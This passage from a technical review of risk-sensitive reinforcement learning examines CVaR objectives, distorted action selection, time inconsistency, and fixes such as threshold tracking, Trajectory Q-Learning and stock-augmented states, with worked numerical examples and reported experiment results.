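Settings that were nominally more cautious led to more failures. At a CVaR level of 0.25 on the easy layouts, only 1.3% of runs timed out, so about two thirds ended in a collision or outside the permitted area. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to lost information, since CVaR at 0.25 ignores three quarters of the return distribution. The mismatch described above is another possible cause, because the critic had learned the returns that follow an action when the boat chooses its later actions by the mean.

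Their own method randomly varies the quantile weights during training, by smaller amounts as training goes on. When acting, it scores each action by the lowest value it gets from any set of weights within a small distance of equal weighting. On the hard layouts this succeeded 86.7% of the time, against 82.7% for the same network acting on the mean. At the distance they selected, the rule approximately subtracts a tenth of a standard deviation from each action's mean, so the best agent in the study was very nearly risk-neutral.

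For an indoor drone, the permitted distance was even smaller, and the penalty is just over a hundredth of a standard deviation. The method reached the goal in 84.3% of runs, compared with 70.2% for IQN with its best fixed CVaR level. Collision rates were similar, at 7.0% and 6.2% respectively. Zhang and colleagues did not report the CVaR of returns in either task.

Caution can also stop an agent from finding the safe option. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks with a reward to maximise and a separate cost to keep below a limit. In one maze, the long route always costs 4, while the short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, which happens 15% of the time. The limit of 5 applies to the average of the worst 5% of costs, which rules out the short route. Its overall average cost is 4.7, below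 the limit, and a risk-neutral agent took it in all ten training runs.

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, an established method that trains its actor against the CVaR of a cost critic, learned the long route in only six of ten runs, and in only three of ten when the guard was present 10% of the time. In the failed runs the agent took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to overestimated costs on the long route, which discouraged the agent from exploring it. When they added a bonus for exploring actions whose reward or cost is uncertain, the agent found the long route in ten and eight runs respectively. These training success rates show that the method could learn the safe policy but had difficulty finding it without the bonus.

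### Tail results for whole episodes

McCarthy and colleagues also measured the CVaR of episode cost in larger tasks, with ten training runs and 100 test episodes for each. High costs are bad, so CVaR here averages the highest ones. In PointGoal1, a simulated robot must reach a goal among hazards, and the cost limit is 10. The risk-neutral agent had a CVaR of 25.4 over the worst half of episodes. The established risk-averse method reduced this to 8.7 and lost only 4% in reward. In PointButton1, where some of the hazards move, that method slightly exceeded the limit with 11.9, while the version with the exploration bonus met it with 9.6.

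These are large reductions, but part of them may not come from accounting for the tail. The risk-neutral agent was supposed to keep its average cost at or below 10, but it averaged 15.5 and 19.7. Any agent that enforced its constraint properly would also have had lower costs in the tail.

The same problem affects their test on heating and cooling a building through power cuts. The monthly cost limit was 720, and the risk-neutral agent averaged 773. The established risk-averse method had a CVaR of 700 over the worst 5% of episodes, against 861 for the risk-neutral agent, but its reward was much lower. During the power cuts, it broke the temperature limits only slightly less often, 70% of the time instead of 73%, and left slightly more of the building's energy demand unmet.

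*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), which also constrains the CVaR of an IQN cost critic, bounds the error in its CVaR estimate. If the root-mean-square error of the quantiles is at most δ, the error in CVaR at level ε is at most δ/√ε, or about 3.2δ at ε = 0.1. An engineer can then tighten the cost limit by that amount. In practice δ is unknown, so the paper uses the training loss instead. But that loss compares the critic with targets built from its own estimates, so it can be low even when the estimates are wrong.

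Théate and Ernst tested their mixed score on three nine-square grids and reported the mean and the 10% VaR of the episode's total reward. In one grid, the agent chooses between a goal worth 0.3 on average and a goal that is usually worth 1 but is worth −1 a quarter of the time. The ordinary agent had a mean of 0.3 and a VaR of −1.25, while the risk-sensitive agent had a mean of 0.1 and a VaR of −0.13. In the other two grids, the risk-sensitive agent again had a better VaR and a lower mean, but the difference in means was smaller. The method therefore improved the tail of the whole-episode return. However, each grid offers little more than one choice of route from a fixed start, and when the only decision is made at the start, the future return is the same as the whole return.

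Ma, Chen and colleagues published the fullest comparison. They placed a danger zone between an agent and its goal, where the agent receives random penalties that are more likely near the centre. The agent is a simple moving point in one task and a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, in the other. The Ant must also learn to walk at the same time. They trained each version five times and tested each run on 100 episodes. All figures below describe returns over whole episodes.

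| Actor trained on | Point: mean | Point: CVaR at 0.1 | Ant: mean | Ant: CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −7.20 | −13.61 | −442 | −813 |
| CVaR at 0.25 | −7.13 | −11.04 | −427 | −776 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | −7.35 | −10.80 | −920 | −1623 |
| Wang, risk-averse | −7.12 | −11.28 | −384 | −651 |

The results for the point are the best evidence for the method. Each CVaR agent did best on the measure it was trained for, and training on CVaR at 0.1 improved that measure by about a fifth with almost no loss in the mean. With the Ant, however, the same training made CVaR at 0.1 twice as bad as it was for an agent that ignored risk, and the Wang distortion did best on every measure. Ma, Chen and colleagues explain that an agent trained on the worst tenth of outcomes gives too little weight to good ones and so explores too little.

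That explanation is plausible, and it means that the Ant results provide little evidence about whether the objective itself is the right one. The point results are also limited, because every episode begins at a random position and the reward depends on the distance to the goal. The worst tenth of episodes therefore includes some that merely began far away, which the policy cannot control. Without the best achievable CVaR for comparison, it is also unclear how much the policy could still have improved.

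*RS-Diffuser* (2026), which uses a distributional critic to guide a planner, reports the same kind of measure for offline versions of the two tasks. In the point task, CQL, an offline method that learns only average returns, had a mean of −7.5 but a CVaR at 0.1 of −43.4, so the mean alone would hide how poor its worst returns were.

Rawat's survey includes a test with an exact benchmark, computed by dynamic programming. A shop orders stock for ten periods. Demand is usually about 3 units per period but jumps to about 10 a fifth of the time, and unmet demand is expensive. Rawat trained IQN ten times without distortion, then tested each network for 50,000 episodes with actions chosen by the mean and 50,000 with actions chosen by CVaR at α = 0.05.

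| Policy | Mean return | CVaR at 0.05 | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQN acting on the mean | 34.9 | −57.5 | 3.21 |
| IQN acting on CVaR | 36.4 | −55.3 | 2.99 |
| Exact solution | 40.4 | −51.5 | 2.56 |

Acting on CVaR improved the CVaR of whole episodes by 2.2. It also raised the mean, by less than two standard errors, even though a risk-averse policy is supposed to give up some average return for safety. The agent also ordered less, although the worst episodes in this shop should be those with many jumps in demand, and a cautious owner would presumably order more to prepare for them. Since the network acting on the mean ordered too much, the distortion may have helped mainly by offsetting that error.

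The exact solution has a better CVaR than either learned policy, so the policy that acted on CVaR was not CVaR-optimal. The experiment does not show how much of this shortfall comes from the selection rule and how much from the network's errors, because the agent that acted on the mean also fell 5.5 short of the exact solution's mean. Separating the two requires a case in which the return distributions are known exactly.

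## What distorted action selection optimises

When an agent knows the exact return distributions, any shortfall in CVaR must come from the selection rule. Most of the theory concerns the version that Dabney and colleagues used with implicit quantile networks, in which CVaR also selects the next action in the learning target:

G(x, a) =ᴰ R + γG(X′, A′), where A′ is the action a′ with the highest CVaR_α(G(X′, a′))

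In general, an agent that follows this rule maximises neither static CVaR, which is applied once to the whole return, nor dynamic CVaR, which is applied again at every step.

### Static and dynamic CVaR

Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, write the recursion for the best achievable dynamic CVaR as

D(x, a) = CVaR_α(R + γ maxₐ′ D(X′, a′))

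The Bellman equation for control can use CVaR in place of the average. Ruszczyński (2010) is credited with showing that some stationary policy is optimal for the resulting objective. The update is a contraction with factor γ, so repeated updates converge to the equation's only solution.

Both the rule and this recursion choose the next action using a CVaR computed in the next state, but the recursion then backs up only that CVaR. An agent that follows the rule therefore chooses later actions much as it would under dynamic CVaR, but evaluates the result using static CVaR.

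*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) points out that a dynamic risk measure is, strictly, any sequence of one-step measures, and that the recursive kind is properly called nested. Most reinforcement learning papers use "dynamic" and "nested" interchangeably.

Static and dynamic CVaR can give quite different values to the same policy. In an example from Rigter, a process makes two random moves, each with two equally likely results, and the worst two of the four possible returns are −4 and −2. At α = ½, static CVaR is their average, −3. Dynamic CVaR takes the worse result at the second move and then again at the first, so its value is −4. Over n steps, dynamic CVaR can put all its weight on paths with total probability αⁿ.

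Dynamic CVaR is sometimes less cautious than static CVaR, however. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, consider an agent that receives a reward of 1 if it survives a series of steps, each with a 5% chance of ending the episode. At α = 0.1, with one step to go, failure makes up half of the worst tenth of outcomes, so both measures give 0.5. With two steps to go, the total chance of failure is 9.75%, so failure makes up nearly all of the worst tenth and static CVaR is 0.025. Dynamic CVaR is 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, ten times as high.

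If we describe the same two steps as one longer step, dynamic CVaR also becomes 0.025, so the score depends on how finely the model divides time. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026), which trains agents to offset financial risks by trading, notes that the value of a nested objective depends on how often the trader rebalances. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) describe nested policies as harder to interpret and often too conservative.

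### Two processes in which the rule misses

Lim and Malik prove by two counterexamples that the rule can miss the optimum of either objective. With α = 0.2 and no discounting, both examples can use the same choice between a sure payoff of 0.05 and a gamble that pays 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 otherwise.

In one process, there is a 0.7 probability that the agent receives 1 and the episode ends before it makes a choice. Otherwise, it chooses between the gamble and the sure 0.05. At that point the worst fifth of the gamble's outcomes are all 0, so the agent takes the 0.05.

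Measured from the start, the gamble has a much higher CVaR. An agent that plans to gamble ends with 0 only if it is unlucky twice, which has probability 0.09. The worst fifth of its outcomes therefore consists of 0 with probability 0.09 and 1 with probability 0.11, so its CVaR is 0.11/0.2 = 0.55. An agent that plans to take the 0.05 ends with it with probability 0.3, which covers the whole worst fifth, so its CVaR is 0.05. Its mean return is also lower, 0.715 against 0.91, and its only advantage is that its worst outcome is 0.05 instead of 0.

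Memory would not have helped, because the best policy, "always gamble", is a stationary Markov policy. The agent could represent it but did not choose it.

In the other process, the agent first chooses between a sure 0.05 and a risky route, which yields 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leads to the gamble, with no further choice. The risky route again ends in 0 with probability 0.09, so its CVaR is 0.55 and the agent takes it. But the gamble has a dynamic CVaR of 0, and every outcome in the worst fifth of the first stage leads to it. The risky route therefore also has a dynamic CVaR of 0, and the dynamic optimum is the sure 0.05.

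| Process | Policy | Static CVaR | Dynamic CVaR | Does the agent choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, then choice | Gamble | 0.55 | 0 | No |
| Chance, then choice | Take 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Choice, then chance | Risky route | 0.55 | 0 | Yes |
| Choice, then chance | Take 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No |

The two processes offer the same pairs of scores, but the agent makes opposite choices in them, so no objective that combines the two scores could explain both choices. The processes differ in whether the agent must decide before or after the first random event.

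In each of these processes the agent reaches one of the two optima, so Muni and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they report that such methods learn a policy that is optimal for neither objective. However, the agent is not guaranteed to reach either optimum, and the designer cannot tell from the learned distributions which one it has missed.

### How large the loss can be

*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a more striking loss. An agent makes two decisions in a row. Each time it can take either a certain loss of 5 or a gamble that wins 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 otherwise. The objective is CVaR at α = 0.1.

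At the second decision, the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes is the loss of 10, so the agent pays 5. At the first decision, gambling would therefore lead to a total of 95 or −15, with a CVaR of −15. Paying leads to a certain total of −10, so the agent pays both times.

If it gambled both times, its total would be 200 with probability 0.81, 90 with probability 0.18 and −20 with probability 0.01. The worst tenth consists of 1 percentage point of −20 and 9 of 90, so CVaR is

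(0.01 · (−20) + 0.09 · 90)/0.1 = 79

No other policy does better, even one that reacts to the first result. (The paper's main table lists 7.9, which omits the division by 0.1, but its appendix gives 79 for the same distribution.) The mean return is 178.

The loss grows with the number of decisions. With ten decisions, the same reasoning applies at every step and the agent ends with −50, while an agent that always gambled would have a CVaR of about 687. Zhou and colleagues are right that the rule can lead to an arbitrarily bad policy.

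A small change to the example shows that the learned scores may not converge. If the agent always gambles at the first step and the sure payment at the second step is 10 instead of 5, both actions at the second step have a CVaR of −10. The agent's CVaR from the start is 79 if it breaks the tie in favour of the gamble and −20 if it chooses the sure payment. The way the agent breaks ties can therefore change the score it maximises, which does not happen when that score is the average.

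### Why plans do not survive

The agent in this example insures against a loss that is mostly harmless. At the second decision, the worst tenth of its outcomes is a loss of 10. But if it gambled at the first decision, nine out of ten of those losses follow a win of 100 and leave it with 90, and only one in ten occurs in a bad episode. An agent that considers only future rewards cannot distinguish these cases, so it accepts a loss of 5 and gives up a likely 100 to avoid every loss of 10.

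This is the time inconsistency that the coin example showed earlier. Suppose the agent has gambled at the first step. If it won, paying gives a total of 95, and gambling again has a CVaR of 90. If it lost, paying gives −15, and gambling again has a CVaR of −20. Paying is better by 5 in both cases. Yet from the start, gambling and then paying has a CVaR of −15, while gambling twice has a CVaR of 79.

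Changing to another distortion would not remove the problem. *Distributional Deep Hedging* cites a theorem about risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, rise by c when every outcome rises by c, and are sensitive to any possible loss. Under the theorem, the only such measures that are time-consistent are those in the entropic family, which includes the average.

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, examine what happens to a plan under this rule, which they call fixed CVaR because the agent uses the same α everywhere. They call the static objective precommitted CVaR. In their example, α = 0.1 and the agent chooses between a certain reward of −4 and a route that yields 2 with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, the route instead leads to a second choice, between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with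 probability 0.1.

Judged from the start, the best plan is to take the route and gamble if the second choice comes up. Its CVaR is 0.7, compared with 0 for taking the route and then the sure 0. Once the agent reaches the second choice, the gamble has a CVaR of −2 and the sure option has a CVaR of 0, so the agent abandons its plan, even though it has learned nothing that the plan didn't already account for.

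This conflict can affect agents in two ways. An agent that replans at every step, each time assuming it will follow its latest plan, starts out expecting 0.7 but later abandons that plan. An agent that has learned under the rule never expects 0.7, because its return distribution at the start already includes its later choice. Both end up with a policy whose CVaR is 0.

If learning under the rule settles, the agent has a policy under which it could not raise the CVaR of its future return in any state by changing only its current action and keeping its later actions the same. Such a policy is an equilibrium between successive decisions and need not maximise anything. In the workshop example at α = 0.85, the owner's choices kept changing because neither of the two simple policies had even this property.

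### The case for caring about risk from now on

One can defend the rule by denying that the start of an episode is special. Once the agent has reached a state, it can no longer receive the rewards it might have received elsewhere, and the people affected by the outcome may care only about what can still go wrong. On this view, an agent that takes the sure option at the last decision acts reasonably. It also acts consistently, because it would do the same whenever it faced the same prospects.

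This argument defends the last decision reasonably well but the whole policy poorly. At the first decision in the example from Zhou and colleagues, the risk from now on is the risk of the whole episode. By that standard the agent gets −10 when 79 was available, because of its own later choice, which improves CVaR at the second step by only 5. An agent with these preferences would want to restrict its later choices in advance. In Gagne and Dayan's example it should accept any certain loss below 0.7 to do so. People may have to give up a lot to bind themselves in this way, but the designer of a program can simply have it keep to the policy chosen at the start.

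*Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) calls this kind of planning resolute and says that people often prefer it when they care about total outcomes. The defence is stronger when the later decision is someone else's. A patient whose treatment began years ago need not accept a risk just because it improved the odds as seen from the first appointment.

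Dynamic CVaR suits someone who wants a cautious evaluation at every step and plans that the agent will carry out, but it has a drawback. Gagne and Dayan extend their example so that the second choice also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of −5, after two further unlikely events. Seen from the start, the −5 has a probability of one in ten thousand, so it hardly changes static CVaR, which is still about 0.6 for the best plan. But dynamic CVaR at α = 0.1 takes the worst tenth at every stage, so the −5 carries back to the start and the agent prefers the sure −4. Distorted action selection does not maximise dynamic CVaR either, so this objective cannot justify it.

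Commitment can also produce behaviour that looks reckless. Gagne and Dayan simulated an agent on a grid above a lava pit, with a reward of 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for quitting on the left and −15 for falling in. Each move might also push the agent downwards, and moves to the right were twice as likely to do so. At α = 0.18, the three approaches led to different behaviour:

- The agent with dynamic CVaR quit from the start.
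- The agent that followed the rule headed for the goal, but turned back to quit if it slipped to a lower row.
- The agent with static CVaR headed for the goal from every square, including those beside the pit.

An agent that started beside the pit with the same α would have quit. The static agent continues because slipping down was already part of the bad tail it had planned for, and within that tail it does best by maximising something closer to the average. At much higher or lower values of α, the three behaved more alike. The researchers computed the static policy with a method that adjusts α from state to state. Hau and colleagues later showed that this method can miss the true optimum, so the simulation is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

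It is not yet known whether people assess risk from the start of a task or from the current decision onwards. Gagne and Dayan fitted their models to the choices of 792 people in a psychological task with two successive decisions per trial. A model that used CVaR described 40% of them better than a model that used only the mean. But the three versions of CVaR gave equivalent results, because the task was too simple to separate them.

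### Lim and Malik's moving threshold

Lim and Malik propose a repair that keeps one return distribution for each state and action. It uses the threshold form of CVaR, in which the best policy for a fixed threshold s is the one with the smallest expected shortfall below s. To find it in general, an agent has to add a running threshold to its state, which Lim and Malik credit to Bäuerle and Ott (2011). Their own agent tracks the threshold but does not learn separate distributions for different thresholds. It acts as follows:

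1. At the start, take the action with the highest CVaR, and set s to the α-quantile of its return.
2. After each reward r, replace s by (s − r)/γ.
3. In the new state, take the action with the smallest expected shortfall E[max(s − G, 0)].

During training, the agent uses the same comparison to choose the next action in the learning target.

In the process where chance came before the choice, the best policy returns 0 with probability 0.09 and 1 otherwise, so its 0.2-quantile is 1. If the agent misses the first payment, s is still 1. The gamble then falls short of s by 0.3 on average, compared with 0.95 for the sure 0.05, so the agent gambles. Its CVaR from the start is 0.55.

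Lim and Malik prove a narrow guarantee for this method. If the CVaR-optimal policy is unique, stationary and Markov, and the agent already has that policy's return distributions, the agent will follow the policy. Under a slightly stronger condition, further updates will also leave the distributions unchanged. The policy must be stationary because a single stored distribution can describe only one way of continuing.

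They do not establish whether learning reaches those distributions from other starting points. According to *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024), the update's behaviour is generally unknown when the current policy is not optimal.

The example with two gambles shows how the method could get stuck on a bad policy. Suppose the agent's estimates describe the policy of always paying 5. The agent pays at the first step, because −10 is better than −15, and sets s to −10. After it pays, s is −5. Paying again causes no shortfall, while gambling has an expected shortfall of 0.5, so it pays again and its estimates appear correct. If s had started at 90, gambling twice would have been optimal. Exploration may lead the agent away from the bad policy, but the theory does not guarantee this.

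Lim and Malik tested the method in three settings. The simplest is a chain of three decisions with γ = 0.9. Each decision is a choice between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Always taking the riskier reward is better for the whole episode when α is above about 0.65, but taking it is better for the last decision alone only when α is above about 0.81. In Lim and Malik's plots, these thresholds are about 0.63 and 0.83. When α is between the two thresholds, an agent that follows the rule is too cautious at the last decision.

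The threshold method had a better CVaR than the rule at every level tested, from 0.5 to 0.9. At the ends of that range, the rule should select the best stationary policy, so its shortfall there must have another cause. Possible causes include learning errors and the threshold agent's ability to adapt to the rewards it has received, which no stationary policy can do.

The second test was to decide when to exercise an option to sell a stock within 100 days. Lim and Malik trained on prices simulated from the 2005–2015 record of ten large US companies and tested on simulated prices and on real ones from 2016 to 2019. The threshold method again did better across the range of α, with the largest gaps at low α. The task suits this method because the agent receives nothing until it exercises the option. The threshold therefore changes only through discounting and depends only on the date, which is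 already part of the state, so a Markov policy is enough. The results on real prices are less reliable than those on simulated prices, because each policy faced only ten real episodes per stock, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 was its worst result.

Lim and Malik trained agents on the Atari game Asterix for CVaR at 0.25 with γ = 0.99. After 30 million steps, the threshold method had the best CVaR overall in three training runs. The distorted action-selection rule did worse than a risk-neutral agent on both the mean and CVaR, whereas Dabney and colleagues had found that it achieved a higher average score on this game. The two tests differ in training and in measurement, since the early part of a game dominates the return when γ = 0.99. Lim and Malik also warn that longer training might change the outcome.

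### Scoring the whole episode

Zhou and colleagues propose a different repair, Trajectory Q-Learning, designed for any distortion risk measure. For each history and action, the agent learns the distribution of the whole episode's total reward, including rewards already received. It then takes the action whose distribution scores best under the chosen risk measure. A recurrent neural network summarises the history, which includes past states and actions but not past rewards.

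This solves the example with two gambles. If the agent gambled at the first step, gambling again gives totals of 200, 90 or −20, with a CVaR of 79. Paying gives 95 or −15, with a CVaR of −15, so the agent gambles again.

Zhou and colleagues prove that switching to the best-scoring action at every history never lowers a policy's score. They could not prove that repeated updates converge from arbitrary starting estimates. Their proofs also assume that transitions are deterministic, so all the randomness is in the rewards. They list this assumption as a limitation and suggest learning a model of the transitions to get around it.

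The repair depends on this assumption. If transitions are deterministic and the history omits rewards, the agent never learns the outcome of any random event. Its risk assessment later in the episode therefore covers the same possibilities as its assessment at the start, so the two assessments cannot conflict. In effect, the agent is choosing a fixed sequence of actions.

The conflict returns when transitions are random. In Lim and Malik's process where the chance event comes before the choice, the history of an agent that reaches the choice shows that it has missed the reward of 1. Its total will then be 0 or 1 if it gambles and 0.05 if it does not, and it takes the 0.05 as before. Adding past rewards to the history would not help, because they do not change how CVaR ranks the actions.

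An agent that ignores past rewards can also miss the best policy. Take the earlier example in which an agent receives 0 or 10 with equal probability and then chooses between a sure 4 and a fair gamble between 0 and 10. At α = ¾, the CVaR is 7.33 if the agent always takes the 4, 6.67 if it always gambles, and 8 if it gambles after a 0 and takes the 4 after a 10. Trajectory Q-Learning cannot find this last policy, because the history of states and actions is the same after a 0 as after a 10. Zhou and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first that can converge to the optimal policy for all distortion risk measures, but this holds only among policies that do not react to past rewards.

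The best policy in this example takes risks when it is behind and avoids them when it is ahead, like the static agent beside the lava pit. Lim and Malik suggest that an agent can take more risk once it has collected enough, but this is true only when its total can no longer fall below the threshold.

The experiments are small. In one, the agent crosses a grid in six moves and loses 2 points per move. Some squares always give 20 points, and others give 100 with probability 0.75. An implicit quantile network trained with the rule learned to visit the safe squares. Lim and Malik's method did slightly better, and Trajectory Q-Learning found the best route. This task meets the assumption behind the method, because the agent's moves are deterministic and only the rewards are random.

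The other experiment uses Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and adds random penalties that are more likely the harder the car pushes. With large penalties, Trajectory Q-Learning clearly outperformed an agent with a distorted critic, and with small ones the two were close. The agent with the distorted critic often failed to climb the hill at all, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its Markov policy. That can't be the whole explanation, because a Markov policy can use the car's position and velocity, which are enough to decide how to climb. Differences in exploration or training may account for part of the gap.

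## Adding the reward collected so far to the state

Lim and Malik's agent tracks a threshold while it acts, but it learns only one return distribution for each state and action, regardless of the threshold. Trajectory Q-Learning learns a separate distribution for each history, but those histories don't include past rewards. A more thorough fix is to add the reward collected so far to the state, so that the agent can learn to act differently depending on how much it has collected.

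### How stock works

Without discounting, the agent only has to add the total reward collected so far to the state. In the earlier square-root example, it has collected either 0 or 10 when it makes its choice. These are now two different states, so a stationary Markov policy on the enlarged state can take the sure 4 in one and gamble in the other.

With discounting, the record needs rescaling, because later rewards count for less. Ávila Pires and colleagues call the rescaled record the agent's stock, c. After a reward r, it becomes

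c′ = (c + r)/γ

Dividing by γ keeps the past in the same units as the rewards still to come. If the agent starts with stock c₀, and Gₜ is the return from step t on, then

c₀ + G₀ = γᵗ(cₜ + Gₜ)

At every step, the stock plus the future return therefore equals the final total times a factor that depends only on the time. A negative stock is like a debt with interest, since each reward reduces it and the remainder grows by a factor of 1/γ.

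The designer can set a target through the choice of starting stock. One of the first examples of a history-dependent policy in the workshop was to run the machine hard until discounted earnings reach 12, then gently. With γ = ½ and a starting stock of −12, the first reward of 8 leaves −4, which doubles to −8. If the machine survives, the second reward of 8 brings the stock to 0. The owner can now follow a stationary policy of running the machine hard while the stock is negative and gently otherwise. With a starting stock of 0, the owner would also need to know the date to convert the stock back into earnings. The designer can also search for the best starting stock over an interval. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) includes this option in its statement of the problem, and CVaR requires the search.

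Enlarging the state is an old idea. Ávila Pires and colleagues credit Kreps with adding a similar record to the state for undiscounted problems in 1977, and *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces the technique to a "summary space" in a 1977 paper. Bäuerle and Ott introduced stock itself in 2011 to optimise CVaR.

*More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2014) extended the approach to general increasing utilities. It showed that one can optimise the certainty equivalent of the total reward by solving an ordinary decision process with an enlarged state. The enlarged state adds two numbers, the discounted total so far and the accumulated discount γᵗ. According to *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018), Bäuerle and Rieder also proved that an optimal policy needs nothing else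 from the history.

### Distributional value and policy iteration

Choosing the best-scoring action in each state works only if the criterion's ranking of returns survives three changes: adding a past reward, mixing with other branches and multiplying by γ. Stock removes the need for the ranking to survive a past reward. To see why, suppose the agent scores its total, c + G, instead of the future return G alone. After one step,

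c + r + γG′ = γ(c′ + G′)

The next stock, c′, includes the reward, so comparing c′ + G′ at the next state already takes the reward into account. Only the mixing and the multiplication by γ can still change the result of that comparison.

Ávila Pires and colleagues use this to build two algorithms for any scoring rule K.

Distributional value iteration starts with a guess at the return distribution for every combination of state and stock. In each pass, it computes the distribution of R + γG′ for every action, using the distributions stored at the next states and stocks. It then adds c to every outcome, scores the result with K, and stores the return distribution of the highest-scoring action.

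Distributional policy iteration starts with a policy instead. It computes the policy's return distributions, switches to the best-scoring action for each pair of state and stock, and repeats both steps.

With a fixed horizon of H steps, both algorithms reach an optimal policy within H passes if K meets the conditions described below. If the process never ends and γ is below 1, the bound on the gap between the policy's score and the best achievable score shrinks by a factor of γ per pass. The bound also depends on how sensitive the score is to errors, measured by a number L such that moving a return distribution by a 1-Wasserstein distance d changes its score by at most L · d. Suppose L = 1, rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and the initial guess is a return of 0 everywhere. After n passes, the policy from value iteration is within 20 · 0.9ⁿ of the best achievable score, so 73 passes guarantee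 a gap of at most 0.01. At γ = 0.997, the same guarantee takes about 3,700 passes.

The bound holds for all starting stocks at once, so a single computation solves the problem for every target. It applies only to the scores. The distributions may keep alternating between tied policies, as they can when an agent maximises the average.

### The conditions that remain

**Indifference to mixtures** requires that if one set of returns scores at least as well as another from every state and stock, it still does so when the starting state and stock are drawn at random. Every expected utility meets this condition. With a fixed horizon and no discounting, the condition is sufficient, so adding stock makes every expected utility solvable. Without stock, only the average and the exponential utilities were solvable.

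CVaR does not meet the condition, and as the coin example showed, recording past reward does not solve the problem. Objectives that target a particular distribution of returns fail in the same way. Suppose a designer wants returns of 0 and 1 to be equally likely, and scores each policy by the Wasserstein distance between its return distribution and this target. A coin flip sends the agent to one of two rooms, and in each room it can take a reward of 0 or 1. Within either room, both choices are at distance ½ from the target, so the agent is indifferent and may take 0 in both rooms. Taking 0 in one room and 1 in the other would match the target exactly. The right choice in one room depends on what the agent would have done in the other, which it cannot tell from its past rewards.

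**Indifference to γ.** Multiplying two returns by γ must not reverse their order. An expected utility meets this condition if there is a positive constant κ such that, for every x,

u(γx) = κu(x) + (1 − κ)u(0)

κ is √γ for the square root, γ for u(x) = −|x| (the negative distance from a target), and γ² for u(x) = −x².

Exponential utilities have no such constant. In the workshop at λ = −0.8, the best plan was to switch from gentle to hard running after three periods. Stock does not affect how an exponential utility ranks actions, so distributional value iteration applies λ = −0.8 in every period and never switches. A policy based on stock could carry out the best plan, because gentle running raises the stock from 0 to 10, 30 and then 70, and the owner could switch at 70. The algorithm does not find this policy because it compares actions as if the process were starting in the current period.

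Whether an objective meets the condition can also depend on how the designer writes it. Suppose the aim is a return as close as possible to 10. The designer can write this as a starting stock of −10 with u(x) = −|x|, which meets the condition, or as a starting stock of 0 with u(x) = −|x − 10|, which does not. The second version fails because after one period at γ = ½, the target in current units is 20, while the utility function still uses 10.

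Bäuerle and Rieder's agent avoids this difficulty because it keeps track of γᵗ and can apply u to the total in its original units. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that this is why the older approach does not need indifference to γ. The drawback is that the state must include a second extra number, γᵗ.

**Lipschitz continuity** requires a finite L, and matters only if the process never ends. In the earlier example of an agent that maximises its chance of a positive return, each delay in collecting the reward shrinks the return, but the chance stays at 1 unless the agent waits forever, when it drops to 0.

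If value iteration starts from the optimal distributions, its stored score is therefore 1 after every pass, even though the policy it produces may never collect any reward. Running more passes does not reveal the error. Adding stock to the state does not help either, because stock stays at 0 while the agent waits.

A deadline removes the problem, because waiting at the last step gives a chance of 0. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) solves a finite-horizon problem of this kind with an ordinary scalar recursion. The recursion assigns each final outcome 1 or 0, depending on which side of the threshold the total lies, and works backwards over an enlarged state.

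Ávila Pires and colleagues do not know whether Lipschitz continuity is necessary. For u(x) = −x², they show that the scores need not converge at a common rate for all stocks, but they found no process in which control fails as a result.

Together, the conditions for processes that never end imply that K is an expected utility. If rewards are single numbers, κ must also equal γ. If κ were larger than γ, the utility would be infinitely steep at 0, like the square root, and if κ were smaller, the utility would grow ever steeper far from 0, like the square. A utility that meets the conditions for every discount factor must consist of two straight lines that meet at 0. This covers the average, the distance from a target and the shortfall below a target, but not square-root utility.

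Bäuerle and Rieder's older theory covers more utilities here. It handles infinite horizons when the utility is concave or convex, and *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* shows that value iteration finds the optimum. Value iteration stores one number for each enlarged state instead of a distribution.

### A reward that makes ordinary learning sufficient

A designer who wants to maximise an expected utility can also keep ordinary reinforcement learning and change the reward. Without discounting, replace each reward r by

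u(c′) − u(c)

which is the utility that the reward adds to the total so far. Over an episode of H steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

[u(c₁) − u(c₀)] + [u(c₂) − u(c₁)] + … + [u(c_H) − u(c_{H−1})] = u(c_H) − u(c₀)

If the reward at each step is the change in the utility of the stock, the rewards sum to u(c_H) − u(c₀), where the final stock c_H is the starting stock c₀ plus the return G. The average of this sum is E[u(c₀ + G)] minus a constant, so any algorithm that maximises average total reward will maximise expected utility, provided that its state includes the stock.

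In the square-root example, the first reward of 0 or 10 becomes 0 or 3.16. The choice that follows has these average rewards:

| Already collected | Take the 4 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

An ordinary Q-learning agent would learn to take the 4 in the first case and gamble in the second. Its average total is ½(0 + 2) + ½(3.16 + 0.65) = 2.91, which equals the expected utility of the best policy.

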